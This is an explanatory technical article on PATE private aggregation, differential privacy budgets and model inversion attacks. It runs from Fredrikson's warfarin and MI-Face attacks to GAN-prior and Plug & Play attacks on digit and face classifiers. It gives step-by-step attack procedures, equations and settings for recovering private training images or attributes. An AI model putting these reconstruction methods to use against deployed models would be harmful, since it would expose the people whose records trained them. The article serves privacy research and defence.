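# Model inversion and reconstruction attacks on student models trained by private aggregation

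## How private aggregation trains a student, and what an attacker can see

Private aggregation, in full Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), trains a classifier on sensitive records, such as medical histories or private photographs, so that the owner of the records can publish the classifier without exposing them. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. The owner trains many "teacher" models on separate portions of the private data and has them vote on labels for some non-sensitive inputs. The owner then adds random noise to the vote counts and trains a new "student" model on the winning labels. The owner publishes the student and keeps the teachers private.

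This design was a response to a specific attack. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues took an image classifier trained on faces and adjusted an input step by step to raise the classifier's output probability for one person, which produced a picture of a face. Researchers now call this a model inversion attack. They disagree about whether it works on a student trained by private aggregation and whether it would matter if it did, and the debate has mostly used handwritten digits as the example.

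### The digits and the classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a collection built from scans by NIST, the US standards agency. According to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with grey levels from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink).

An MNIST classifier takes an image's 784 pixel values and returns ten numbers, one for each digit. The numbers are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, such as 0.97 for "7", 0.02 for "9", and 0.01 shared among the other eight digits. The predicted label is the digit with the largest number. An attacker cares about all ten numbers, because a small change to the pixels shifts them a little even when the label stays the same. The task is easy by current standards, and the ordinary network that Papernot and colleagues trained on all 60,000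 images classified 99.18% of test digits correctly.

### Differential privacy

The formal promise behind private aggregation is differential privacy. Take a randomised procedure M, which here means everything from the private data to the finished student. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

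Every possible student is produced with nearly the same probability whether or not one particular image is in the data, and ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a given record was in the training data. If we ignore δ, studying the output can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 1, which is 1.1 to 1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 to 1 at ε = 2, and nearly 3,000 to 1 at ε = 8.

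The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding the bound. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. For MNIST, that means below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the usual choice is 10⁻⁵. The limit matters because the definition allows a method to reveal one or a few training records outright if this happens rarely enough, as *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges.

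*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, rates an ε of up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable. According to the guide, a value above 10 is not sufficient evidence on its own that a model protects anyone. The middle tier reflects common practice more than the protection guaranteed by the differential privacy inequality, whose factor of e^ε reaches about 22,000 at ε = 10.

Under this definition, privacy losses accumulate. Each time the owner computes something from the private data and releases it, the total ε grows, hence the term "privacy budget". Computation alone cannot undo the protection afterwards. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2023) states this as the post-processing theorem: the result of applying any function to a private output satisfies the same (ε, δ), as long as the function does not itself use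 the private data. Training the student on the released labels is post-processing, and so is any attack on the student, however much computing power it uses.

The inequality compares only datasets that differ in one record, so it doesn't hide patterns that many records share. For example, a model trained on MNIST learns that sevens have a bar across the top whether or not any given image is in the training set.

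### From private records to votes

The owner first splits the private data into non-overlapping parts and trains one teacher on each, using any method that suits the data and adding no noise. In the MNIST experiments, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers, so each trained on 240 images. With so little data, the teachers' test accuracy averaged only 83.86%.

Then come the queries. For each query the owner shows one public image to all the teachers, and each teacher names a digit. Write n_j(x) for the number of teachers that assign digit j to image x. Releasing the plain winner would be risky, because in a near tie one teacher settles the result, and one private record may have settled that teacher. So the 2016 mechanism adds an independent random number to each of the ten counts and releases only the digit with the largest noisy total:

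f(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }.

Lap(1/γ) is a draw from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails, with a spread set by 1/γ. The MNIST experiments used a spread of 20, so γ = 0.05. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy, though one sentence of the 2016 paper gets this backwards.

The votes and noise in this example query are invented, but a lead this wide is typical. On average, the gap between the two digits with the most votes exceeded 60% of the number of teachers.

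| Digit | Votes | Noise | Noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −14.2 | −12.2 |
| 1 | 9 | +31.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 8 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | +8.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 5 | −41.6 | −36.6 |
| 5 | 2 | +5.1 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 1 | +17.3 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 196 | −26.4 | 169.6 |
| 8 | 3 | −9.7 | −6.7 |
| 9 | 20 | +12.8 | 32.8 |

The owner releases the label "7" and nothing else from the table.

Now swap one private image for another. That image sat in one teacher's portion, so the other 249 teachers trained on exactly the same data as before and vote as before. The remaining teacher might change its mind about this query, and the analysis assumes the worst, that it may change in any way at all. Say it moves from "7" to "1". The count for 7 drops to 195, the count for 1 rises to 10, and the other eight stay put. That is the most one record can do to one query. With noise of spread 20, a theorem in the 2016 paper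 turns it into a bound of 2γ = 0.1 on the ε of a single query, so one record changes the probability of any label by a factor of at most about 1.105. (The paper's experimental section quotes 0.05 per query, which does not match its own theorem.)

In this example even 0.1 is pessimistic. By another formula in the paper, noise has at most about a 0.2% chance of overturning a lead like this one. The released label would almost certainly be "7" with or without the record, so an observer learns almost nothing about the record from it. Papernot and colleagues built their accounting on this. For 100 queries, adding up the worst case for each query gives ε = 10, a sharper general rule for combining queries gives 5.80, and an analysis that accounts for strong agreement among the teachers gives 2.04.

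That last figure depends on how the teachers voted, and therefore on the private data, so the owner cannot safely publish it as it stands. The 2016 paper reports it without the noise needed to publish it safely, and puts the scale of that noise below 0.5 for MNIST.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. LeCun and colleagues report that about 250 people wrote the 60,000 training digits, or about 240 images each. Unless the owner keeps each writer's images together when splitting the data, one writer's digits end up with many teachers, and removing that writer could change many votes. The published ε is for a single image, and the protection for a person is much weaker.

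### Gaussian noise and declining to answer

Two years later Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, changed the mechanism in two ways that have lasted.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, whose tails fall off much faster. If the leading digit is ahead by four times the noise scale, the chance of releasing the wrong label is on the order of e⁻⁴, about 2%, with Laplace noise, and on the order of e⁻¹⁶, about one in ten million, with Gaussian noise. Wrong labels are bad for the student, and uncertain ones use more of the privacy budget under data-dependent accounting, so the change helps both the student's training and privacy. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compared a family of noise shapes by how often the vote returned the true winner, and found the Gaussian close to the best.

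The other change lets the owner decline to answer. Queries on which the teachers disagree use the most privacy budget and are the most likely to produce a wrong label, so the 2018 mechanism, Confident-GNMax, tries to skip them. The owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold T. If the result is below T, the student gets no label for that image and discards it. Otherwise, the owner adds fresh Gaussian noise, with a smaller standard deviation σ₂, to all ten counts and releases the label with the highest noisy count, as before.

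For MNIST the settings were T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40, with the same 250 teachers. The threshold check uses privacy budget on every query, answered or not, which is why σ₁ is so large. That much noise makes the filter rather crude. The query in the table above, with 196 votes for "7", would pass about 49% of the time. A unanimous vote would pass 63% of the time, and a vote with only 100 for the leader would still pass about 25% of the time.

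Confident-GNMax is still in use. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) applies it unchanged to models that make predictions from tables of data.

### Training the student

Once the owner has enough labels, the private data is no longer needed. In the 2016 MNIST experiment, the student had 9,000 public images, and the teachers labelled as few as 100 of them. The student also learned from the other 8,900 by a semi-supervised method. A second network produced fake digits, and the student had to tell them from real images while learning to classify the labelled ones. It learned what handwriting looks like in general from the unlabelled images, and the names of the classes from the teachers' votes.

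The student reached 98% accuracy, although the noisy vote that labeled its training data was right on 93.18% of test images. Once the student is trained, the owner can delete the teachers. Answering queries no longer involves the private data, so the privacy loss stays fixed however many queries the public sends.

| MNIST student | Labels released | ε (at δ = 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% |
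| Laplace noise, 2016 | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% |
| Gaussian noise with refusals, 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% |

These results are historical, and the differences between them are smaller than they look. The 2016 paper tested its students on the 1,000 images left over from the test set, so the increase from 98.00% to 98.10% is one more image classified correctly. That gain came with ten times as many labels and a rise in e^ε from about 8 to about 3,000.

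The 2018 row can be checked using concentrated differential privacy, a convenient measure of privacy loss for Gaussian noise. Its single parameter, ρ, adds up from query to query. Each answered query adds ρ = 1/σ₂², here 1/1,600, so 286 of them add about 0.18. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this converts to an ε of about 3.05, not counting the threshold checks. The published 1.97 is lower because it too accounts for the teachers' agreement. The 2018 paper estimates that making this lower figure safe to publish increases it by less than 50%.

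### Where the public images came from

The "public" images in these experiments were the MNIST test set, which the researchers in both cases say they used to simulate public data. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues shuffled its 10,000 images and gave the student 9,000. The 2018 paper describes splitting the set in half, with one half for the student and the other for testing.

The simulation gives the student better public data than it might have in practice. LeCun and colleagues built the training and test sets from the same two NIST collections in equal parts, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, and made sure only that no writer appeared in both sets. The public images therefore follow the same distribution as the private ones. They are also plentiful, since *Cold Case* (2019) retraced the procedure from the original NIST files and recovered 50,000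 test images that had gone missing. A hospital that wanted to train a student on its patients' scans would need a large stock of similar scans that it could use without objection, and it may not have one.

According to Wahdany and colleagues, every earlier method of this type needs unlabelled public data from the target distribution, and such data is often missing in sensitive fields. They instead generate the queries, drawing random table rows using only the permitted range of each column. At ε = 10 this did slightly better than a rival method that used real rows as queries (71.2% balanced accuracy against 68.6%), but at ε = 1 it did worse (55.6% against 61.3%). They supplied the rival's "public" rows by holding back 30% of the training data, much as the MNIST experiments had done ten years before. Random rows work for tables with a few bounded columns, but random pixels would not look like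 digits, so image tasks still need realistic public data.

The overlap between public and private data makes attacks on an MNIST student hard to interpret. If an attack produces a convincing seven, its shape may have come from the public sevens the student trained on, and the private sevens may have contributed only the label.

### The main alternative, DP-SGD

Most private training adds noise to the model's updates instead. In DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues set out in their 2016 paper, one model trains directly on the private data in many small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which the model's weights should move to fit that example better. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to C, which limits the influence of any single example. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to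 C, averages, and updates the weights. A running account of the privacy loss over all the steps gives the final (ε, δ). There are no teachers and no public data, and the released model is itself trained on the private images, through noisy gradients. On MNIST, DP-SGD reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε of 0.5, 2 and 8, again with δ = 10⁻⁵. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) call it the most widely used technique and put the time for one pass through the data at 10 to 30 times that of ordinary training.

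On those numbers, private aggregation looks clearly better than DP-SGD, and the 2016 paper presented it that way, while granting that the DP-SGD result started from a weaker baseline model. But *DPMLBench* (2023) compared the two on several tasks and network designs and found that private aggregation failed to beat plain DP-SGD at most settings. This was partly because it is hard to find a good number of teachers, because with too many, each has too little data. The ε values are also not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual DP-SGD figure covers adding or removing a record, and it can double when converted to cover replacing a record. The vote bound of private aggregation is the same in both cases.

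### What an attacker holds

For Chen and colleagues, the first question in judging a private method is which parts the public will be able to see. In private aggregation, the attacker gets the student, including its weights. The owner keeps the teachers, their votes, the noise and the private images. The attacker may well also have the public images and a full description of the algorithm and its settings.

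Papernot and colleagues argue for assuming that the attacker can inspect the student's weights, which is called white-box access, and the privacy proof covers this case. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs to the student and read the outputs, which may be all ten probabilities or just the label. White-box access is stronger because an attacker who has the weights can run the student on any input and also compute exact gradients. These give the direction in which to change each pixel to make the student more confident of a "7", and inversion attacks use them heavily.

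The privacy proof covers the noisy labels as well as the student. It treats the labels as released and the student as computed from them, so an attacker who obtained the labels would gain nothing beyond what ε already allows. In Wahdany and colleagues' version, the owner publishes the labels. The "student" is a list of invented rows with their noisy labels, which a frozen model uses to make predictions. However, an attacker with continued access to the teachers could submit the same image repeatedly and might average out the noise to estimate the vote counts. Each repetition would spend more of the privacy budget.

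The attacker's prior, meaning what they know beforehand, matters as much as their access. For MNIST the prior is strong, since anyone can download tens of thousands of digits and train an image generator on them. In the extreme case, an informed attacker knows every training record except the one under attack. Abadi and colleagues (2016) considered a similar adversary, who may control some or even all of the rest of the training data, and differential privacy also holds against this adversary.

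This literature describes four kinds of attack. Model inversion uses a model to work out what inputs of a given class look like, or to guess a person's hidden attribute. On MNIST it typically yields a class representative, a generic seven that need not match any training image. Record reconstruction recovers a particular training record, for example the seven that one high-school student wrote on a form, to within a stated error. Membership inference decides whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Property inference estimates a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of its digits that came from high-school students.

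Differential privacy protects against these attacks to different degrees. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning notes that the definition directly limits the success of membership inference and protects against reconstruction, while several attempts to use it against property inference have failed. Sources disagree about what model inversion recovers. NIST classifies it as data reconstruction but says it cannot directly reconstruct the training data, only images that resemble it. Abadi and colleagues (2017) class Fredrikson's work as extraction of training data. They say extraction is hard to define formally, and aim instead to prevent membership inference because extraction seems harder. Papernot and colleagues (2016) describe what Fredrikson recovered as individual faces from the training data.

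## How inversion attacks are run against a digit classifier

The first model inversion attack targeted a medical formula with only a handful of inputs. It combined how well each candidate input fitted the model's output with how common that input was. When the same researchers moved on to images, they left out how common each input was, and most later work on inversion has focused on restoring that information.

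### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

Warfarin keeps blood from clotting, and the right dose varies as much as tenfold between patients. Too little can cause a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain a good part of the variation, so medical researchers have published formulas that predict a patient's dose from those genes, age, height, weight and other medication. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) ran such a formula in reverse to guess a patient's genetic variants, and named the attack model inversion.

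Their formula was a linear regression fitted to 2,644 patients. The attacker has the formula, its typical error, and the share of patients with each value of each attribute. The attacker also knows the target's stable dose and either the target's age, race, height and weight, or everything except the two genes. The attack then goes as follows.

1. List every complete set of attributes that agrees with what the attacker knows about the patient.
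2. Run each set through the formula to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each set by how likely the patient's real dose would be given that prediction, multiplied by how common each of its attribute values is.
4. Add up the weights for each variant of the gene, and guess the variant with the largest total.

In symbols, the score of a variant v is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · Π_i p_i(x_i),

where the sum runs over the candidate sets x that contain v, y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted one, p_i gives the frequency of each attribute value, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a real dose y when the formula predicts f(x). For a linear regression, π is a bell curve whose width is the formula's published error.

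In an invented case, an attacker knows everything about a patient except which of three VKORC1 variants they have. The patient takes 25 mg a week, and the formula's typical error is 10 mg.

| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit to the real dose | Share × fit | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 45 mg | 0.14 | 0.049 | 8% |
| A/G | 34% | 33 mg | 0.73 | 0.247 | 42% |
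| A/A | 30% | 23 mg | 0.98 | 0.294 | 50% |

The attacker guesses A/A, the rarest of the three.

Multiplying the frequencies together treats the attributes as independent, which they aren't (height and weight are correlated, for example). The attacker has only the separate frequencies, and independence is the assumption that adds the least information to them. Under that assumption, this guess has the lowest expected error rate, but Fredrikson and colleagues point out that it can do badly when the attributes are strongly correlated.

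On real patients the attack named the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, against 36% for always guessing the commonest one. That was about five points short of a model trained directly to predict the gene. For CYP2C9 it gained nothing, and the directly trained model gained nothing either. The attack was also about three points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. So most of the gain came from a general link between gene and dose, which the formula would contain whoever had been in the study. (The same paper tried differentially private versions of the formula, with results that both of the first two views below rely on.)

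### Drawing a face from a name

This method tries every possible value of the unknown attribute, which is infeasible for an image. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, developed a better method that uses the confidence values prediction services return with their labels.

"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" begins with decision trees, models that sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, to show that confidence information helps an attacker. One tree was trained on a large US social survey, and the attacker tried to infer whether a respondent had watched a pornographic film in the past year. With the older method, only 39% of the attacker's "yes" guesses were right. The published tree also gave the number of training records that had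 gone down each branch. When the attacker used those counts, every "yes" guess was right, but the attack found fewer than 1% of the people who had answered yes. On a smaller survey about steak, which also asked about infidelity, the same attack found 21% of those who had admitted to cheating, again with no wrong "yes" guesses.

For images the attacker needs a search that doesn't enumerate anything. The 2015 paper sets it up as a minimisation. For a target class k, the cost of an image x is

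c(x) = 1 − f_k(x) + Aux(x),

where f_k(x) is the classifier's confidence that x belongs to class k, and Aux is an optional penalty for straying from whatever else the attacker knows, such as a blurred photograph of the target. With only a name to go on, Aux is zero. The algorithm, called MI-Face, then runs like this.

1. Start with an image whose pixels are all zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to every pixel, and move the image a small step λ in the direction that lowers the cost.
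3. Pass the result through a clean-up function.
4. Stop if the cost is no lower than any of the last β costs, or if it has passed a threshold γ, or after α steps. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Return the image with the lowest cost found along the way.

The settings were λ = 0.1, α = 5,000, β = 100 and γ = 0.99. The original gives conflicting rules for using the threshold γ. In the pseudocode, the search stops when the cost falls to γ or below, but in the prose, it ends when the cost is at least γ. Taken literally, the pseudocode would stop after about one step, because even an undecided classifier with 40 people to choose from gives the target a confidence of roughly 1/40, which is a cost of 0.975. The intended rule was presumably to stop when the confidence reached 0.99.

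The faces came from an AT&T Laboratories Cambridge collection of ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Seven of each person's photographs went into training and three into testing. None of the paper's experiments used digits. The researchers attacked three classifiers of increasing complexity.

| Classifier | Test error | Average steps | Average time | Recovered face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
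| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | Sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron (one hidden layer of 3,000 units) | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes | Faint outline |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder (hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units) | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes | Blurry |

For the first two classifiers, the clean-up step did nothing. The third classifier begins with a layer that compresses the image into a short code, and the attacker searched over these codes. At each step, the clean-up function decoded the current code into an image, removed speckle, sharpened the edges, and encoded it again.

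To test whether the recovered images were recognizable, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a recovered image next to five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. For the softmax classifier, 75% of answers were correct overall, and workers identified the target up to 87% of the time when the target was among the five. The most skilled workers were nearly 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower for the other two classifiers, but still at least double that of random guessing.

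The attacks above assumed white-box access. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down and recording how the confidence changes, which takes about two queries per pixel at every step. This worked on the softmax classifier in about a minute and produced images that looked identical to the white-box ones. The researchers estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days on the other two classifiers, because the attack needs thousands of steps on 10,304 pixels. An MNIST digit is much smaller and would need about 1,570 queries per step.

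The black-box attack relies on small changes in confidence, so the obvious countermeasure is to hide them. The researchers rounded the softmax classifier's confidences to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and ran the attack again. At 0.05 the recovered face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image. If a small change to the input moves the confidence from 0.431 to 0.433, both numbers become 0.45 when rounded to the nearest 0.05, so the estimated gradient is zero. This defeats an attacker who keeps making tiny changes, but the researchers say they did not try to adapt the attack to the rounding. Several later attacks, including the one in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), use only the predicted label, which rounding can't hide. Rounding also doesn't help once the weights are public, as they are for a privately aggregated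 student.

### The same attack on a one-layer digit classifier

The softmax classifier gave the best faces, and it is also simple enough to work through by hand. For digits it has one list of 784 weights w_j and one constant b_j for each digit j. It scores an image as z_j = w_j · x + b_j, and turns the scores into confidences:

f_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The logarithm of this is z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives w_k from the first term and Σ_j f_j w_j from the second. Multiplying by f_k turns the gradient of the logarithm into the gradient of the confidence itself:

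∇f_k = f_k · (w_k − Σ_j f_j w_j).

Each w_j can be laid out as a 28-by-28 picture, a template for its digit, with positive weights where ink counts in favour of that digit and negative weights where it counts against. So each step of the attack adds the target's template to the image and subtracts an average of all ten templates, weighted by the current confidences. Since the confidences add up to one, the same thing can be written as a sum of differences:

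∇f_k = f_k · Σ_{j≠k} f_j (w_k − w_j).

Suppose the target is "7". If the constants are equal, the classifier gives every digit confidence 0.1 on the blank starting image, and the first step adds the contrasts between the seven and each of the other nine digits in equal parts. Later, the confidences might be 0.97 for "7", 0.02 for "9" and 0.01 for the rest together. Two-thirds of the update is then the contrast between seven and nine, which adds ink where sevens have it and nines don't, and removes ink from the left side of the nine's loop. The updates also eventually shrink, because their overall size is proportional to f_k(1 − f_k), which is 0.09 at the start, peaks at 0.25, and falls to 0.03 when the confidence in "7" reaches 0.97. An attack therefore becomes very slow once the classifier is confident in the target, which also matters for the newest attacks.

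Because the search starts from a blank image and only adds these differences, the result is always a mixture of nine fixed pictures, each the seven's template minus one of the others. If a pixel has the same weight in all ten templates, the attack leaves it blank even if every seven in the training set has ink there. The recovered image shows how the seven's template differs from the others, so there is no reason for it to match any training image.

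The templates themselves come from the training images in a simple way. If training starts with all weights at zero and uses ordinary gradient descent with step size η, each template ends up as

w_k = η · Σ (1[y_i = k] − f_k(x_i)) · x_i,

summed over every training image x_i, with label y_i, at every step. The bracket is positive for images of class k and negative for the others, and it is largest for the images that the classifier finds hard. A template is therefore a weighted sum of training images, with the class's own images added and everyone else's subtracted.

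This explains much of the difference between attacks on faces and on digits. In the AT&T data, each class is one person with seven training photographs, so the template is close to a blend of them, and a stranger can match it to a photograph of that person. Each MNIST class has about 6,000 images by a couple of hundred writers, so the same algorithm, working just as well, returns, for example, a blurred 7 that doesn't resemble any particular writer's.

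### Why convolutional networks return noise

MI-Face mostly fails on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image in several layers and make up most practical image classifiers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran it against three deep networks that each recognised 1,000 celebrities. The attacked networks gave the recovered images the labels the attacker wanted, but a separate face classifier recognised the intended person in none of them. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, got the same kind of meaningless pattern from a smaller face network.

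These images are adversarial examples, inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class although a person sees nothing of that class in them. Training constrains a network's answers only on images that resemble the training data, which are a minute fraction of all possible settings of 784 pixels, so its confidence on other images can be anything. Changing every pixel by an amount too small to see can still shift the score a lot, because the 784 effects add up. Gradient descent finds this kind of change first because it raises the confidence fastest. The one-layer classifier avoids adversarial examples only because its attacker can move in just nine directions, each a blend of real images. In a convolutional network, the gradient changes with the image and can point in almost any direction.

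How much an inversion attack reveals depends on which features the network has learned to use. People can see some of the features that help predict a class, but others are imperceptible patterns, which can support accurate classification while meaning nothing to an attacker. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) argues that several well-known defences against inversion protect training images because the network relies on these imperceptible features.

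MI-Face fails only partly on digits. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a small convolutional network trained on the digits 5 to 9, and their judge recognised the intended digit in 40% of the MI-Face images, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

One remedy is to penalise images that look like static. Yang and colleagues list several such penalties from earlier research, including those on very large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and they also count the denoising and sharpening in MI-Face. These remove speckle but contain no information about faces or handwriting, and results on large networks stayed poor.

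### Searching with a learned prior

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given class k is proportional to p(k | x) · p(x). MI-Face maximises only p(k | x), so it does not rank a real seven above static that the classifier labels a seven with equal confidence. The warfarin attack avoided this problem by multiplying each candidate's fit to the model by its frequency. For images, p(x) is too complicated to look up in a frequency table, but an attacker can train a network on other images to approximate it.

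Zhang and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator D scores how real an image looks. In the first stage of the attack, both train on public images that needn't have labels or show anyone in the private data. The discriminator learns to score real images above generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its own. The researchers added a term that rewards the generator when the target classifier responds differently to images from different latent vectors. If the classifier responded the same way to all of them, the attacker couldn't use it to choose between them.

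The second stage looks for the latent vector that minimises

−D(G(z)) + λ · (−log f_k(G(z))).

The first term penalises images that look fake, and the second penalises images for which the target classifier assigns a low probability to class k. The weight λ was 100. The attacker takes 1,500 gradient steps from each of five random starting values of z and keeps the result with the lowest class term.

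The classifier's gradient still points towards imperceptible patterns, but a step in z can change the picture only in ways the generator can produce. With a generator trained on handwriting, the gradient can make a stroke longer, thicker or more slanted, but the part of it that would add static has no effect. Peng and colleagues (2025) describe this as a projection onto the generator's images, and found that an attack succeeds more easily when the classifier's gradients already align with those images.

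The judge recognised the intended person in 28%, 44% and 46% of the attacks on the three face networks, compared with zero for MI-Face. Using public images of 100 people instead of 1,000 lowered the attack's accuracy by about seven points at most. Using images from a different collection, with differently framed photographs and more sunglasses, lowered it by more than 20 points, but aligning and cropping the faces recovered most of that loss.

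The digit experiment was the harder test of the idea. The target classifier trained on the digits 5 to 9, about 34,000 images, and the generator on the digits 0 to 4. The attacker had never seen a seven, and the judge still recognised the intended digit in 80% of the recovered images, twice the rate of MI-Face. Strokes, curves and loops are common to all handwriting, so the generator supplied them and the classifier supplied the arrangement. That arrangement must have come from the private images, because the generator alone did about as well as random guessing. (The researchers ran the attack on MNIST classifiers trained with DP-SGD too, and those results are the main evidence for the second view below.)

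An attack of this kind returns the single most convincing seven, although the private data contained many sorts of seven, with and without a crossbar. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) searched for a distribution of latent vectors instead of the best one, using an objective that rewards both accuracy and variety. On faces and chest X-rays, their samples were more accurate, realistic and varied than those of earlier attacks.

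### Training a network to run the classifier backwards

MI-Face and the generative attack run a new search for each class, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a second network once to turn the classifier's outputs back into images. The attacker needs only black-box access and a set of images broadly similar to the private ones. For training, the attacker sends each image *a* to the classifier, records the vector of probabilities *F*(*a*), and trains the inversion network *G* to minimise the squared difference between *G*(*F*(*a*)) and *a*.

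The main refinement handles classifiers that reveal only their top few probabilities. The attacker truncates each probability vector the same way before training, keeping the m largest values and setting the rest to zero. With m = 2, (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). An inversion network trained on full vectors produced unusable images from truncated ones, but a network trained on truncated vectors could handle them.

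If someone posts the scores that a classifier gave their photograph, an attacker can feed those scores into the inversion network and get back an approximation of the photograph. Private training does not protect against this, because it covers only the training records, not the images that people later send to the model.

The other use is the relevant one for a student model. For m = 1, the attacker trains the inversion network on the top value alone, then feeds it a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros everywhere else, and the network returns an image for that class. Against a classifier of 530 people's faces, this gave recognisable portraits of people whom the inversion network had never seen. The portraits were always frontal, even though the private photographs showed faces at all angles, because the network is trained to minimise average squared error. The image that does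 this is the average of all the images that could have produced a given output. Given only a class label, an ideal inversion network would therefore return roughly the average of the attacker's own images that the classifier puts in that class.

On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on five randomly chosen digits and the inversion network on the other five. The inversion network reconstructed individual images of the digits it had not seen fairly well from their full output vectors. It did much worse when trained on photographs of animals and vehicles instead. They showed portraits reconstructed from class labels for faces but not for digits.

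### Recovering images from the model alone

All the attacks since MI-Face use outside images, so when one gives a good result, it is unclear how much came from the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, used no outside images. They wanted to make a smaller copy of a classifier whose training data was no longer available. (They call the original a teacher and the copy a student, but neither has anything to do with private aggregation.) To get training images for the copy, they trained a generator against the original classifier alone, using the classifier as the discriminator and keeping its weights fixed.

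A classifier's output doesn't show whether an image is real, so the attack uses three signs that an input resembles the training data. First, the classifier should assign a high probability to one class, whichever class that is. Second, the last layer before the output should have large activations, as it tends to for real images but not for random ones. Third, the classifier should predict each class about equally often over a batch of generated images, since MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit. The generator is trained to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties, one for each sign.

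The original classifier scored 98.91% on MNIST test digits. A copy trained on the generated images reached 98.20%, compared with 94.56% for a copy trained on a different collection of handwritten digits and 88.01% for one trained on random noise. Removing the class-balance penalty while keeping the other two reduced accuracy to 42.07%, because the generator produced an uneven mix of digits. The average of the generated images in each class resembled the average training image of the corresponding digit.

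The copy's accuracy doesn't measure how good the images are, since pure noise also gets a copy to 88%. The objective doesn't reward individual images for looking like handwriting, and the averaged digits show only that the classifier contains the rough shape of each class. But they show this without an outside prior, which none of the GAN attacks can do.

### Attacks in 2026

Current attacks keep the generative design and improve each part of it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The attacker first draws many latent vectors and keeps those whose images the target classifier scores highest. The attacker then uses the classifier's outputs to optimise these vectors, applying random transformations to the images along the way, which makes fragile adversarial patterns less likely to survive. Finally, the attacker keeps the images that still score highest under random alterations.

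The standard version, the Plug & Play attack by Struppek and colleagues (2022), searches the latent space of StyleGAN2, a high-resolution image generator. To keep the search from stalling, it replaces the class term that Zhang and colleagues used, −log f_k, with a distance measure called the Poincaré loss. The gradient of −log f_k shrinks toward zero as the confidence nears one, much as in the softmax calculation above, so a latent vector that reached high confidence early with a poor picture would never improve.

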